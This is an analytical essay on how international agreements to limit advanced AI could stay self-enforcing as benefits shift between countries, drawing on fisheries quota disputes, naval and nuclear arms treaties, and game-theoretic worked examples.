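# How international AI agreements could survive shifts in which countries benefit: the evidence from fisheries treaties

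## What fisheries treaties and AI agreements divide between countries

A fisheries treaty is an agreement between countries that catch the same fish. The members limit their combined catch so that enough fish survive to breed, and they divide the permitted catch among their fleets. The shares usually depend on where the fish lived, or which fleets had been catching them, when the members negotiated. But in recent decades many fish populations have moved toward the poles as the sea has warmed. Some countries have since found far more fish in their own waters than their shares let them catch, and several sharing arrangements have broken down as a result.

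Governments that want to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by agreement face a similar difficulty. Terms that suit every member at signing may suit some of them badly a few years later, when one country has caught up with another or a country outside the agreement has learned to build advanced models. Coastal states have dealt with shifts of this kind since the late 1970s, so their record is a sensible place to look for terms that last.

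### How countries share a fish stock

A shared fish stock is a fish population that two or more countries catch because it crosses their sea borders or the high seas, the waters beyond any country's zone. According to *Shared fish stocks*, an overview by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, such stocks may have supplied close to a third of the world's marine catch in 2001. Some hardly need joint management. Adult scallops on Georges Bank, which Canada and the United States share, barely move, so in the 1980s boats on one side of the border could probably harvest them without much effect on the other side. Cooperation requires countries to spend money and give up some sovereignty, which is worthwhile mainly where one country's catch reduces another's.

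The basic law is the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, concluded in 1982 and in force since 1994. Under Articles 56 and 57, a coastal state has sovereign rights over the fish in its exclusive economic zone (EEZ), the waters up to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) from its coast. Under Article 61, it decides how much fleets may catch there, but it must take the best available scientific evidence into account and protect the fish from overfishing.

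If a stock stays inside one zone, one government can do all of this. Neighbours who share a stock first have to agree on a catch limit. In the northeast Atlantic, governments negotiate a yearly limit for all of them together, called the total allowable catch (TAC), starting from advice by the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body that estimates the size of each stock and how much fleets can safely take the following year. For 2026, ICES advised a haddock catch of no more than 108,301 tonnes in the North Sea and nearby waters, and the United Kingdom, the European Union and Norway adopted exactly that figure, as they recorded in the European Commission's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025). For cod, the headline advice was a catch of zero, while a less cautious calculation, which kept the zero only for the southern part of the stock, came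 to 12,280 tonnes. The three parties settled on 14,034 tonnes, together with new closures to protect spawning fish.

Each country's quota is its percentage share of the total allowable catch (TAC). The Norwegian government's *2013 Joint Stock Quotas in the North Sea* lists a cod TAC of 26,475 tonnes, with 17 per cent (4,501 tonnes) going to Norway and 83 per cent (21,974 tonnes) to the EU. For saithe, a relative of cod, Norway's share was 52 per cent and the EU's was 48 per cent, and the EU then transferred a further 300 tonnes to Norway.

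The percentages in the table show "zonal attachment", the share of a stock that lives in each country's waters. Countries use it to claim a share of the catch. In the fullest version of the method, scientists follow a typical year class (all the fish born in one year) through its life and survey every quarter how much of it is in each zone. A country's zonal attachment is the sum of the quarterly amounts in its zone, divided by the sum for all waters. The North Sea percentages use a simpler measure, the distribution of fish large enough to catch. The main rival claim is based on historical catch, which favours the fleets that started fishing earliest. FAO's *Working Group A* on allocation concluded that countries apply these two criteria more than any others.

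Neither criterion is law, and the Convention has no explicit rule for allocating quotas of a stock that crosses borders (Gullestad, Sundby and Kjesbu, 2020, *Management of transboundary and straddling fish stocks in the Northeast Atlantic*). In the 1970s, Norway and the Soviet Union had poor data on where Barents Sea cod were and disagreed about the border, so they split the catch equally after setting some aside for other countries. Russia and Norway still do this. They set the total allowable catch of cod for 2027 at 325,000 tonnes (Nilsen, 2026, *Norway and Russia agree to increase cod and haddock quotas*). About 14 per cent goes to third countries, which leaves Norway and Russia roughly 140,000 tonnes each before they trade quotas with each other.

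The law also does not guarantee that neighbouring countries will agree. Under Article 63, states that share a stock "shall seek" to agree on the measures it needs, so they only have a duty to try. If they fail, each may manage the fish in its own zone, which FAO accepts as consistent with the Convention. Article 64, on tuna and other species that migrate long distances, is a little firmer: the states concerned "shall co-operate". Caddell (2022), in *Where's the Catch?*, calls the wording of Article 63 insipid. He also points out that a coastal state's decisions on giving other countries access to its surplus fish are in principle outside the Convention's compulsory dispute procedures, although the position is less clear for stocks that cross borders. A 1995 agreement added principles and dispute procedures for stocks that reach the high seas, but it did not prescribe specific management measures.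 No higher authority has the power to set the countries' shares.

### What happens when the fish move

Much of the present system was negotiated in the late 1970s. Gullestad and colleagues note that this was the end of a cold phase in the North Atlantic, when fish generally lived further south than they do now. According to the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable fisheries, the distribution of 16 of 21 key species in the northeast Atlantic has changed since 1985, and half of those changes took fish across the borders of important management areas. A researcher wrote in The Conversation that shared stocks will shift in 81 per cent of the world's EEZs by the end of this century.

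Fixed shares stay the same when fish move. Norway and the European Community, the EU's forerunner, agreed their North Sea percentages in 1979. Four decades later, Gullestad and colleagues found them unchanged, although cod spawning had retreated to the north and north-east of that sea. In December 2025 the Norwegian delegation signalled that it would ask the EU and the United Kingdom to review the shares for some of their joint stocks. Hake is a harder case because the EU had always set the catch limit alone, so there were no shares to review. Hake then spread into Norwegian waters, and Norway's landings, mostly accidental catch in nets set for other species, rose from about 530 tonnes in 2002 to about 5,300 tonnes in 2017.

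Governments can also agree on a catch limit but not on how to divide it. Norway, Russia, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and the EU share a large herring stock in the Norwegian Sea. From 2017 they again agreed each year on the total allowable catch, but not on each party's share. Each set its own quota, and in 2018 and 2019 those quotas added up to 132 per cent of the agreed total. (The mackerel dispute, which began when that species reached Iceland in large numbers, followed a similar course.) The common rules on reporting and inspection continued, so cooperation broke down only partly.

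Norway and Russia have split Barents Sea cod equally since 1977, even though the stock has shifted north and east with warming. Gullestad and colleagues attribute the durability of such arrangements to the small number of parties and to stocks whose migrations vary less from year to year. What each country could get without the agreement also matters. Fisheries economists call this the threat point, and a plainer name is the outside option.

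A made-up example shows how the outside option works. Countries A and B agree on a total allowable catch of 100,000 tonnes and split it 80 to 20, matching the share of the fish in each country's zone. Without an agreement, both would overfish, the stock would shrink, and their combined catch would settle at 60,000 tonnes, divided in proportion to the fish in each zone. Later, the fish move until half are in each zone.

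| Yearly catch in tonnes | Under the agreement | Alone, before the fish move | Alone, after the fish move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80,000 | 48,000 | 30,000 |
| Country B | 20,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 |
| Both together | 100,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

At first, B catches 20,000 tonnes a year under the agreement, compared with the 12,000 it could catch alone. After the fish move, B could catch 30,000 tonnes alone, but its quota is still 20,000, so it has a reason to leave. The agreement is as productive as before, and the two countries together still catch 40,000 tonnes a year more than they would if it collapsed. A could give B 15,000 tonnes of its quota and keep 65,000, and both would still catch more than they could alone. But A may not agree to this, because its fishing industry has come to regard the full 80,000 tonnes as its own.

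### What an AI agreement could divide

Unlike a fisheries treaty, an AI agreement has no fish stock to divide, so its designers would first have to decide what it shares out. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five arrangements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on sensitive exports. It also lists other scholars' proposals for AI, including international bodies that would set standards, monitor compliance, detect unauthorised development or certify national regulators, and a joint project to develop the most advanced systems safely. To analyse who would benefit and who would bear the burdens, most of these proposals can be treated as limits on compute, rules on testing and releasing models, or arrangements for access to chips or models.

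A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. A cap on any single training run is the same for every country, but it heavily constrains the leading country and has no effect on a country whose developers train far below it. A cap on the compute that each country holds is closer to a fishing quota, because the members must agree on both a total and how to divide it. The effect of either kind of cap can change while the limit stays fixed. Better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same compute, so the gap in AI capability between two countries with equal caps can still grow.

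Rules on testing and release divide costs and delays between members, rather than a quantity. Members might require developers to test each new model for dangerous abilities before release, or forbid them to publish the weights of certain models (the numbers that training produces, which let anyone with the hardware run the model). Most of the cost and delay falls on the countries with leading developers. A country without leading developers gets the protection at almost no cost, but it starts to bear the costs and delays if its own companies catch up.

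Access arrangements, by contrast, give countries something. A country that accepts limits might receive advanced chips, or the use of models that run in another country's data centres. Wasil and colleagues found a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, both of which support peaceful uses of the technology they police. Access can serve as a side payment, meaning money, access or another benefit that makes staying in the agreement worth a country's while. The Pacific Salmon Treaty between Canada and the United States provides a fisheries example. The value of access can fall quickly, since a country that learns to make its own chips has less reason to honour limits it accepted to buy them.

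One agreement can combine all of these and will probably divide votes as well. On the IAEA's 35-member board, 13 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology. Under a similar rule for AI, countries would have to decide what happens to the seats when the list of advanced states changes.

As of December 2026, international commitments on advanced AI are voluntary or still in draft. They have no long record to examine, which is one reason to look at older agreements.

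### Income, security and reduced danger

Fishing countries argue mostly about one benefit, the catch, which they can measure in tonnes. A state judging an AI agreement has at least three benefits to consider. The first is income, which includes what its companies earn from chips and models and what the rest of its economy gains from using them. The second is security advantage, the military, intelligence or cyber lead that AI gives it over rivals. This depends heavily on the capability gap, which is how far one country's best models trail another's, usually given in months, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The third is reduced danger, meaning a lower chance of accidents, of misuse by criminals or terrorists, and of systems that nobody controls. Countries have some common ground on this third benefit, since more than 20 governments, including those of the United States and China, acknowledged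 risks from misuse and from misaligned AI at a summit in Britain in 2023.

A country's income from AI, its security advantage over rivals and its benefit from reduced danger can change independently. A country might build a thriving industry on foreign models and gain income without narrowing the capability gap. A rival might close that gap and end the leader's security advantage while the leader's companies keep earning as much as before. If models become more dangerous, reducing the danger is worth more to every country, including one that has lost income and security advantage. That country may then have a better reason to stay in the agreement than it had when it signed.

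In the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, one benefit disappeared while the rest of the bargain stood. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and wide-ranging inspections, and in return the other parties were to lift economic sanctions. In 2018 the United States withdrew and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran's obligations and the safety they gave other countries had not changed, but Iran lost much of the income it had bargained for. According to Wasil and colleagues, Iran kept complying at first, then cut back its compliance as the sanctions tightened.

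### The question for a designer

No higher authority can compel states to keep such an agreement, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning each member must prefer keeping it to leaving. What terms would make each state still prefer to stay after a change in which countries benefit?

A large total gain is not enough if one important member would be better off outside the agreement, as country B was in the example. Each important member must also remain better off inside at later dates, when the capability gap and the income may be very different from what they were at signing. The terms include the sharing rule, which sets how limits or benefits are divided, along with side payments, the procedure for changing the deal, the admission of new members and the response to cheating.

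It is hardest to determine what would happen after a country left. In the fishing example, B's departure ended the agreement for both countries. If the other members of an AI agreement would keep their limits, a state that left would still benefit from much of the reduction in danger without having to limit itself, so the prospect of losing that benefit would give it little reason to stay. That prospect becomes a strong reason to stay if the state's departure would end the whole agreement.

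## How far fisheries are a guide to AI

Fisheries are a fair guide to how countries share an income that moves between them. They are a poor guide to military power, because a country does not become more dangerous to its neighbours when mackerel move into its waters. Arms control treaties are a better precedent for that. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 both had to cope with changes in what their members wanted or could do.

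### What fisheries and AI have in common

The mackerel dispute shows what fisheries and AI have in common. Coastal states in the northeast Atlantic had agreed on mackerel shares since 1999. Around 2007, the fish appeared in large numbers near Iceland, whose catch grew nearly thirtyfold between 2006 and 2010, according to *The Fish That Ate an Agreement* (Kapstein, Maureaud and colleagues, 2023). No authority could impose a settlement. Every country wanted the others to fish less, since a larger stock would benefit them all. Iceland, now in a stronger bargaining position, regarded the old quotas as void, while the others wanted to keep the historical shares and give Iceland much less than it claimed.

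Nobody knew how many mackerel would stay near Iceland, or for how long. Kapstein and colleagues put most of the blame on this uncertainty. A country that cannot tell whether the fish will still be there in ten years has a reason to catch them now.

States that tried to limit AI would be in a similar position. None could compel another, and each would be safer if the others held back. Their shares would reflect the capability gap at signing, and they would probably argue about its size. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, but any such figure depends on which models and tests one compares. AI has no established counterpart to ICES and its yearly advice. A country that expects to lose its lead soon has the same reason as Iceland to use it quickly.

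### Where AI differs

A trained model, unlike a fish, can be used by many countries at once, so a leading country gives up much less by offering access than a fishing country does by giving up quota. This strengthens the fisheries lesson that side payments can hold an agreement together. The lessons about dividing a fixed total still apply to compute, because a chip in one country's data centre is not available to another's. Some AI violations are permanent because models can be copied, and governments cannot recall a model once its weights are public. They can often repair a year of overfishing by cutting later catches, although some stocks never recover. Penalties after a violation, which may be enough for fisheries, therefore offer less protection for AI.

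The lessons about compensation apply less well to AI where rivals compete for military advantage. In the earlier example, countries A and B could settle their dispute with a transfer of quota because their agreement produced a surplus. Military advantage between rivals has no surplus to share. Military competition also makes inspection harder, because a state may be hiding what inspectors need to see.

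Private companies matter in both fields, but they hold more of the benefit in AI. Governments hand out fishing quotas and can track most fishing vessels by the electronic signals the vessels broadcast. AI companies own their models, and much of the evidence of what they are doing is a trade secret. Wasil and colleagues give a precedent from biological weapons, where the United States rejected a proposed verification method partly to protect proprietary information. Fisheries are therefore a weaker guide to detection methods for AI, but the lesson that domestic industries resist a smaller share probably applies more strongly. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet the letter of any condition for loosening a compute cap, whatever the condition's purpose, and to use the last years of a fixed-term agreement to prepare for its end.

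The plainest difference between fisheries and AI is the speed of change. Marine species have been moving poleward by about 60 kilometres a decade on average, and the North Sea quota shares lasted for four decades. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, according to Finke, and the quickest plan for one drawing a gigawatt of power is 12 months. The survival of fixed shares for decades in fisheries is therefore weak evidence for fixed shares in AI, and the lessons about forecasting and regular review become more important. Sudden shifts in fisheries also deserve the most attention, so mackerel, where the agreement was upset within a few years, is a better model for AI than North Sea cod.

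AI also has fewer important players. An agreement between the United States and China could benefit from small numbers, as the Barents Sea cod agreement seems to have done, although it would probably end if either country left. Outsiders can threaten even a two-country agreement. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which it had signed with the Soviet Union to restrict missile defences. President George W. Bush's stated reasons included possible attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states, none of which had been party to the treaty. The fisheries lessons about newcomers therefore apply more strongly to AI, where a single newcomer could remove the reason for the whole agreement.

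### Why a rival may not believe a rising state's promise

Military advantage creates a further difficulty, which political scientists call the commitment problem. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that because war is costly, there should usually be some division of whatever is in dispute that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to agree on it is that each side has private information about its strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. Another, the commitment problem, is that they cannot trust each other to keep the deal, even if both know all the facts.

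Fearon's example is a pair of gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings often make cooperation possible because each side can punish the other later, but a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate.

The problem develops more slowly when one state is gaining strength. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power can explain several kinds of war, including preventive war, in which a state attacks before its rival grows too strong. An example with invented numbers shows why the size of the shift matters.

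A leader and a rising state divide a benefit worth 100 in each of two years. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on, but the fighting destroys a fifth of each year's benefit. This year the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning, so fighting now is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72 a year to it, or 144 over the two years. Next year the rising state will have the 90 per cent chance and will be able to insist on 72 of the 100, which leaves 28 for the leader. Even if the rising state gave up the entire benefit this year, the leader would get only 100 + 28 = 128 by keeping the peace, so it prefers to fight now.

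Both states would do better than by fighting if they split the benefit 75 to 25 in each year. The leader would get 150 instead of 144, and the rising state 50 instead of 16. But nothing would stop the rising state from demanding 72 next year, so the leader has no reason to believe a promise to accept 25. If the shift is smaller, and the rising state's chance of winning reaches only 50 per cent, it can insist on 40 next year. The leader could then get as much as 160 without fighting, which is more than the 144 it would get by fighting. With these numbers, peace becomes impossible once the rising state's chance of winning passes 70 per cent.

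For an AI agreement, "fighting" could mean refusing to sign, leaving early, cutting off a rival's chips or sabotaging its data centres. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's account to actual war and argues that private information and, especially, commitment problems create a significant risk that one state will strike first.

Fisheries offer little experience of commitment failures. Most of the countries in the mackerel dispute were military allies, they had dealt with one another for many years, and they could monitor each other's boats. Kapstein and colleagues conclude that commitment failures do not seem relevant to that dispute. Iceland's extra mackerel gave it no means of coercing Norway, and Norway could not have kept the fish in its own waters by acting early.

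### The Washington Naval Treaty

The great naval powers did face this problem after the First World War. The United States, Britain and Japan were all planning larger battle fleets at a time of economic strain. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they stop building battleships, scrap some that they already had and hold their fleets to a fixed ratio. Five countries signed the resulting treaty in February 1922. It set these ceilings, which are in the text printed as the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924):

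| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ships compared with the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |

Capital ships were battleships and other large, heavily gunned warships. With some listed exceptions, no member could start building a new one for ten years. Shipyards in member countries also could not build a warship for a non-member that exceeded the treaty's limits for a ship of that type.

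Japan objected to the ratio because its strategists doubted that 60 per cent would be enough to win a battle against the American fleet in the Pacific. A faction under Vice Admiral Katō Kanji wanted at least 70 per cent. The head of the delegation, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60 per cent in return for an agreement that the United States, Britain and Japan would not add fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands. Without strong forward bases, an American fleet would be weaker when it reached Japanese waters. The agreement on bases was a side payment to Japan in the form of security, which suggests that rivals can sometimes compensate each other for a military disadvantage with concessions on something other than the item they are limiting.

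American negotiators also had the advantage of unusually good information about Japan's outside option. Their codebreakers were reading Japanese cables, which confirmed press reports of the terms Tokyo would accept, according to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute.

For about five years the treaty worked well, and the members scrapped ships as required. But it did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and competition moved there. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree limits on them. In London in 1930, Japan accepted 69.75 per cent of American strength in these smaller ships overall, but little more than 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. The Americans softened the heavy cruiser limit by agreeing to finish their last ships of that type late, so Japan would have 72.2 per cent in 1935 and a falling share afterwards. The compromise got the parties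 past the immediate dispute, but also gave Japanese critics a date after which Japan's position would get worse.

*The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada 1993) uses Japanese naval records to show that opposition inside Japan's navy had been growing since 1922, largely out of sight. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi needed the emperor's help to get the London treaty approved. Hamaguchi was shot six weeks later and eventually died of his wounds. Katō Kanji's allies then pushed the treaty's supporters out of influential posts.

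In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, explained that his government wanted the "discontinuance of the ratio system". *Full Security*, a press report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, adds that Japan considered the existing terms inadequate for its defence and wanted the same upper limit for all. Hull (1934) replied for the United States in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, arguing that countries with different defensive needs should have equal security, which did not require equal fleets. On 15 January 1936, at a second London conference, the American delegate Davis (1936) again rejected the common limit, and the Japanese delegation walked out. The treaty expired for every member at the end of that year.

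In explaining why the naval treaty ended, the Naval Institute's history puts more weight on changes in ideas, economics and politics than on Japan outgrowing its share. Fleets had become a measure of status, so a permanent 60 per cent looked like an insult. Governments had cut naval spending in the 1920s to help their economies, but in the 1930s they were finding that spending on warships could revive them. American and British leaders were also confident of winning a naval race. All three countries had better alternatives to the treaty than before, or believed they had, and none of them fought hard to save it. Designers of an AI agreement should therefore watch what members think they could do without it, and pay as much attention to the leading members as to the dissatisfied one.

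### Civilian benefits in exchange for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty used a different bargain. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear work. In return, Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members that can help them develop it to do so (UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*). Article VI commits every member to negotiate towards disarmament.

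Finke counts 190 states in the treaty, and North Korea is the only one to have used its withdrawal clause. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The cut-off date works much like a claim from historical catch, since it rewards the countries that had nuclear weapons first and doesn't let later nuclear powers join as nuclear-weapon states. The treaty has survived this, but the resentment has lasted. In May 2026 the members' review conference failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes an argument over wording on Iran, which wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that were under international inspection. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation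 and peaceful uses.

The record supports giving countries civilian technology in return for restraint, up to a point. This probably works best for states with little prospect of building a weapon or little need for one. The technology can also change the balance the treaty is meant to protect, because civilian nuclear work gives a country skills and materials that are useful for weapons. Powell also treats this as a commitment problem, because a concession that strengthens the other side now leads to larger demands later. Advanced chips would be a concession of this kind. Access to models running in the supplier's own data centres would be safer for the supplier, which could switch it off, but the recipient would value it less for that reason.

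### The case for the comparison and the case against it

The best reason to study fisheries is the number of cases. States have rarely agreed to limit a powerful technology, but some have renegotiated fish quotas every year for decades. Outsiders can often see what those states agreed to and how much they then caught.

Another argument is that mackerel should have been an easy case. Most of the countries were wealthy democracies that could have compensated the losers and turned cheating boats away from their ports. If they still failed, rivals with more at stake are likely to struggle with the same problem. On this view, fisheries failures are a better guide to AI than fisheries successes. A sharing rule that broke down between friendly neighbours is unlikely to work between the United States and China, while one that worked for cod might still be too weak.

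That argument has a gap, because the fishing countries may not have tried very hard. Losing a mackerel quota hurts an industry but does not endanger a country. Finke suggests that states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they considered nuclear war an unacceptable risk. If governments came to see AI the same way, they might accept terms that fishing countries would reject.

The main objection to the comparison is the commitment problem. A leader that expects a rival to overtake it and then dictate terms will care little about a well-designed sharing rule. One reply is that an AI agreement could slow the shift itself. Fisheries ministers cannot control sea temperatures, but a compute cap might slow the growth of AI capabilities. This matters because, in Powell's account, the dangerous shifts are both large and rapid. However, a cap that held the leader still while others caught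 up would hasten the shift the leader feared.

Hardware might also make some promises believable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an added processor that could let others verify what the chip has done and will do. A rising state could then commit to limits on its future use of compute that its rivals could check. This is still a proposal, and Aarne and Petrie expect that existing commercial designs would often not be secure enough. Rivals would have to trust a shared design or combine parts made by each side, and they would also need to watch the factories. The members would still have to renegotiate which chips the system covered as technology changed.

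The objection about speed is harder to answer. The naval treaty required two years' notice to end it, more than three times as long as the seven-month lead that Finke assumes. Even the year between talks on fish quotas is longer than that lead. An AI agreement that relied on renegotiation could be out of date before its members met, so at least some of its limits would have to adjust by a method agreed in advance.

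## Testing whether every country still gains by staying in

When an agreement adjusts its limits by a method set in advance, the adjustments should aim to keep every important member from preferring to leave. Fisheries economists have turned this aim into conditions that designers can check before anyone signs, and again whenever the capability gap or the income from AI changes.

### Three conditions for a lasting agreement

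*Climate, Competition and the Management of Shared Fish Stocks* (Miller, Munro and Bjørndal, 2004) sets out three conditions for a cooperative arrangement. First, it should be impossible to make one member better off without making another worse off, which game theorists call Pareto optimality. Second, each member should get at least as much as it would outside the arrangement, which they call the individual rationality constraint. Third, the arrangement should be resilient, meaning that it keeps meeting the first two conditions as circumstances change.

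Waste shrinks the gains that members can divide. If one fleet can catch a tonne of cod at half its neighbour's cost, quotas that give most of the fish to the costlier fleet waste money. Both countries could gain if the cheaper fleet caught more and its government shared part of the saving with the other country. A compute cap so broad that it stopped companies running harmless weather models would also be wasteful, and would leave members with less to offer a country considering leaving.

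What a country could gain outside an agreement can change while the agreement stays the same. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a two-player diagram in which an unforeseen change in climate helps one player and harms the other. The player that gained would now do much better alone than under the original terms. Without side payments, no other terms would satisfy both players either, because they can only rearrange the fishing. A tonne that one fleet gives up may be worth much less to the other. If the players can pay each other, they can choose the fishing plan that earns the most in total and divide the proceeds in any proportion.

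The payoffs in the diagram are present values, which add up all future returns and give less weight to distant years. A country that expects its position to improve may therefore put up with poor terms for a while.

### A worked example

Suppose an agreement between countries A and B yields benefits worth 100 a year, of which A gets 60 and B gets 40. If either left, the agreement would end for both, and A would get 45 a year and B 25. Each would lose by leaving, so both stay. The table adds two later situations, also with invented numbers.

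| Situation | A's outside option | B's outside option | Both together | Yearly payment from A to B that keeps both in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 45 | 25 | 70 | None needed |
| B catches up | 30 | 45 | 75 | Between 5 and 30 |
| B catches up and outside options are higher | 40 | 65 | 105 | No payment works |

When B catches up, it gets 40 inside and could get 45 outside, so it gains by leaving. Paying B 5 would make staying as good as leaving. A would fall from 60 to 30 if B left, so it could pay up to 30 before it also preferred to end the agreement.

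The size of the payment within that range affects how long the agreement lasts. A payment of exactly 5 leaves B with no reason to stay if its outside option rises by even 1, so A will soon have to negotiate again. A payment of 17.5 gives A 42.5 and B 57.5, which puts each of them 12.5 above its outside option and leaves room for a further shift in either direction.

In the last row, B needs at least 25 more to stay, but A can give up only 20 before it would do better by leaving. In general, some payment will keep both countries in whenever their outside options add up to no more than the agreement yields. Here the outside options add up to 105 and the agreement yields 100.

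This last case is unusual in fisheries, because two countries can rarely do better in total by overfishing, but it could arise in AI in two ways. The agreement might restrict profitable models that turn out not to be very dangerous, so that the two countries really would be better off in total without it. Or both governments might be too optimistic, each believing that it would win a race. They cannot both be right, but each would act on its own belief. Better information about each other's models might then bring the two figures back below 100, while a larger payment from A would not be available.

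Greater danger has the opposite effect. If models became more hazardous and both outside options in the last row fell by 10, to 30 and 55, a payment between 15 and 30 would keep both countries in.

### How a binding treaty can stop working

Even a legally binding treaty must pass this test. Miller and colleagues point out that a dissatisfied member can undermine an arrangement in many ways without formally withdrawing or clearly breaking its terms. Their example is the Pacific Salmon Treaty of 1985.

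Salmon hatch in rivers, feed at sea and return to their home river to spawn, so boats from Canada and the United States catch some of each other's fish. Under the treaty, each country was supposed to receive benefits equal to the salmon its own rivers produced, but the two governments never agreed on a formula to measure this. They assumed that American catches of salmon from Canada's Fraser River would roughly balance Canadian catches of coho and chinook salmon from Washington and Oregon, and they capped the catches.

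When Canada and the United States signed the Pacific Salmon Treaty in 1985, their negotiators did not know that the climate of the North Pacific had changed abruptly in 1977. Survival improved for young salmon in the Gulf of Alaska and fell sharply along the American west coast. Alaska's harvest rose from fewer than 22 million salmon in 1974 to almost 218 million in 1995. Its boats fished harder where pink salmon mingled with Canadian stocks, and so caught more Canadian fish. Canada could not make up the difference by catching more American fish in the south, because coho and chinook had become too scarce for its boats to reach their catch limits, and it returned to fishing aggressively.

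The treaty required the parties to renegotiate the fishing rules often. It gave an effective veto to Canada and to each of three American commissioners, one for Alaska, one for Washington and Oregon, and one for the tribes with treaty fishing rights. The southern American states offered concessions, but Alaska refused to because it saw only uncompensated costs for itself. In 1993 the parties could not agree on a full set of rules, and cooperation collapsed, although the treaty remained legally binding. The governments did not repair the treaty until 1999.

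Alaska was not a party to the treaty, but it could stop the treaty from working, and it had little or nothing to gain from it. The test therefore has to cover anyone who can block an agreement from inside a member country. In the United States, a treaty on AI might depend on the Senate to ratify it, later Congresses to fund it and a handful of companies to cooperate with inspectors. An agreement could be worth 60 to the country as a whole and still leave one of them worse off.

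The salmon case also shows how hard it is to notice that a country no longer gains by staying in. Neither side's fishery managers recognised the climate shift until long after it had contributed to the collapse. They had expected stocks to grow mainly through hatcheries and river restoration, and had set catch ceilings to reward whichever country invested in that work.

### Current profits are a poor stand-in for the outside option

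While an agreement is in force, nobody observes what countries would earn without it, so researchers may use something easier to measure. In *Climate change, shifting threat points, and the management of transboundary fish stocks*, Sumaila, Palacios-Abrantes and Cheung (2020) projected where three fish stocks shared by Canada and the United States would live under lower and higher greenhouse gas emissions, and worked out how the profits would divide between the two countries. With high emissions, Canada's share of the profit from cod rises considerably, while the shares for halibut stay about the same.

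In the study, bargaining strength changes a lot for cod, in contrast to halibut, so the same two countries could need a flexible deal for one stock and a simple one for another. But the study uses current profits as the threat point, instead of what each country would earn if cooperation broke down. Where countries already manage a stock together, current profits partly reflect that cooperation.

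The substitution can overstate or understate what a country needs to stay in the agreement, as the earlier example of a 100,000-tonne catch shows. If the current catch is the threat point, A seems unable to accept less than its current 80,000 tonnes, although it would lose 50,000 of them if the agreement collapsed after the fish moved. B seems content with 20,000 tonnes, although it could catch 30,000 alone. So the change in Canada's cod share is good evidence that the present terms will come under pressure, but weak evidence about whether either country would leave.

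Negotiators of an AI agreement could easily make the mistake of using today's market shares or company revenues to estimate what each country would earn outside it. A leading country's current income depends partly on rivals not having caught up yet, and a follower's may depend on chips that it would lose if it left.

### Why large groups are hard to hold together

When an agreement has many members, a country that leaves can enjoy most of the benefit and bear none of the burden, provided the others carry on. The economist Scott Barrett built his theory in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) on this problem, known as free riding. Barrett calls an agreement stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

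*The economics of international agreements* (Barrett, 1995), a report for the FAO, gives a numerical example in which ten identical countries each decide how much pollution to cut. Each unit cut is worth 10 to each of the ten countries, and a country's cost rises with the square of the amount it cuts. A country acting alone cuts 40 units, because a further unit would cost it more than the 10 it would gain. Members of an agreement also count the benefit to one another, so they cut more as the membership grows.

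| Number of members | Cut by each member | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider | All ten countries together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

With three members, an outsider gets 6,200 but would get only 5,600 by joining, so it stays out. A member gets 4,600 and would get the same if it left, so it has no reason to leave. The agreement therefore settles at three countries and achieves about 12 per cent of the possible gain.

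An agreement among all ten countries would be far better for everyone, but it would not last. If one country left, the other nine would cut pollution by 360 units each instead of 400. The country that left would lose 7,200 in benefits from the extra pollution but save 19,800 in costs, so it would end up with 32,600 instead of 20,000.

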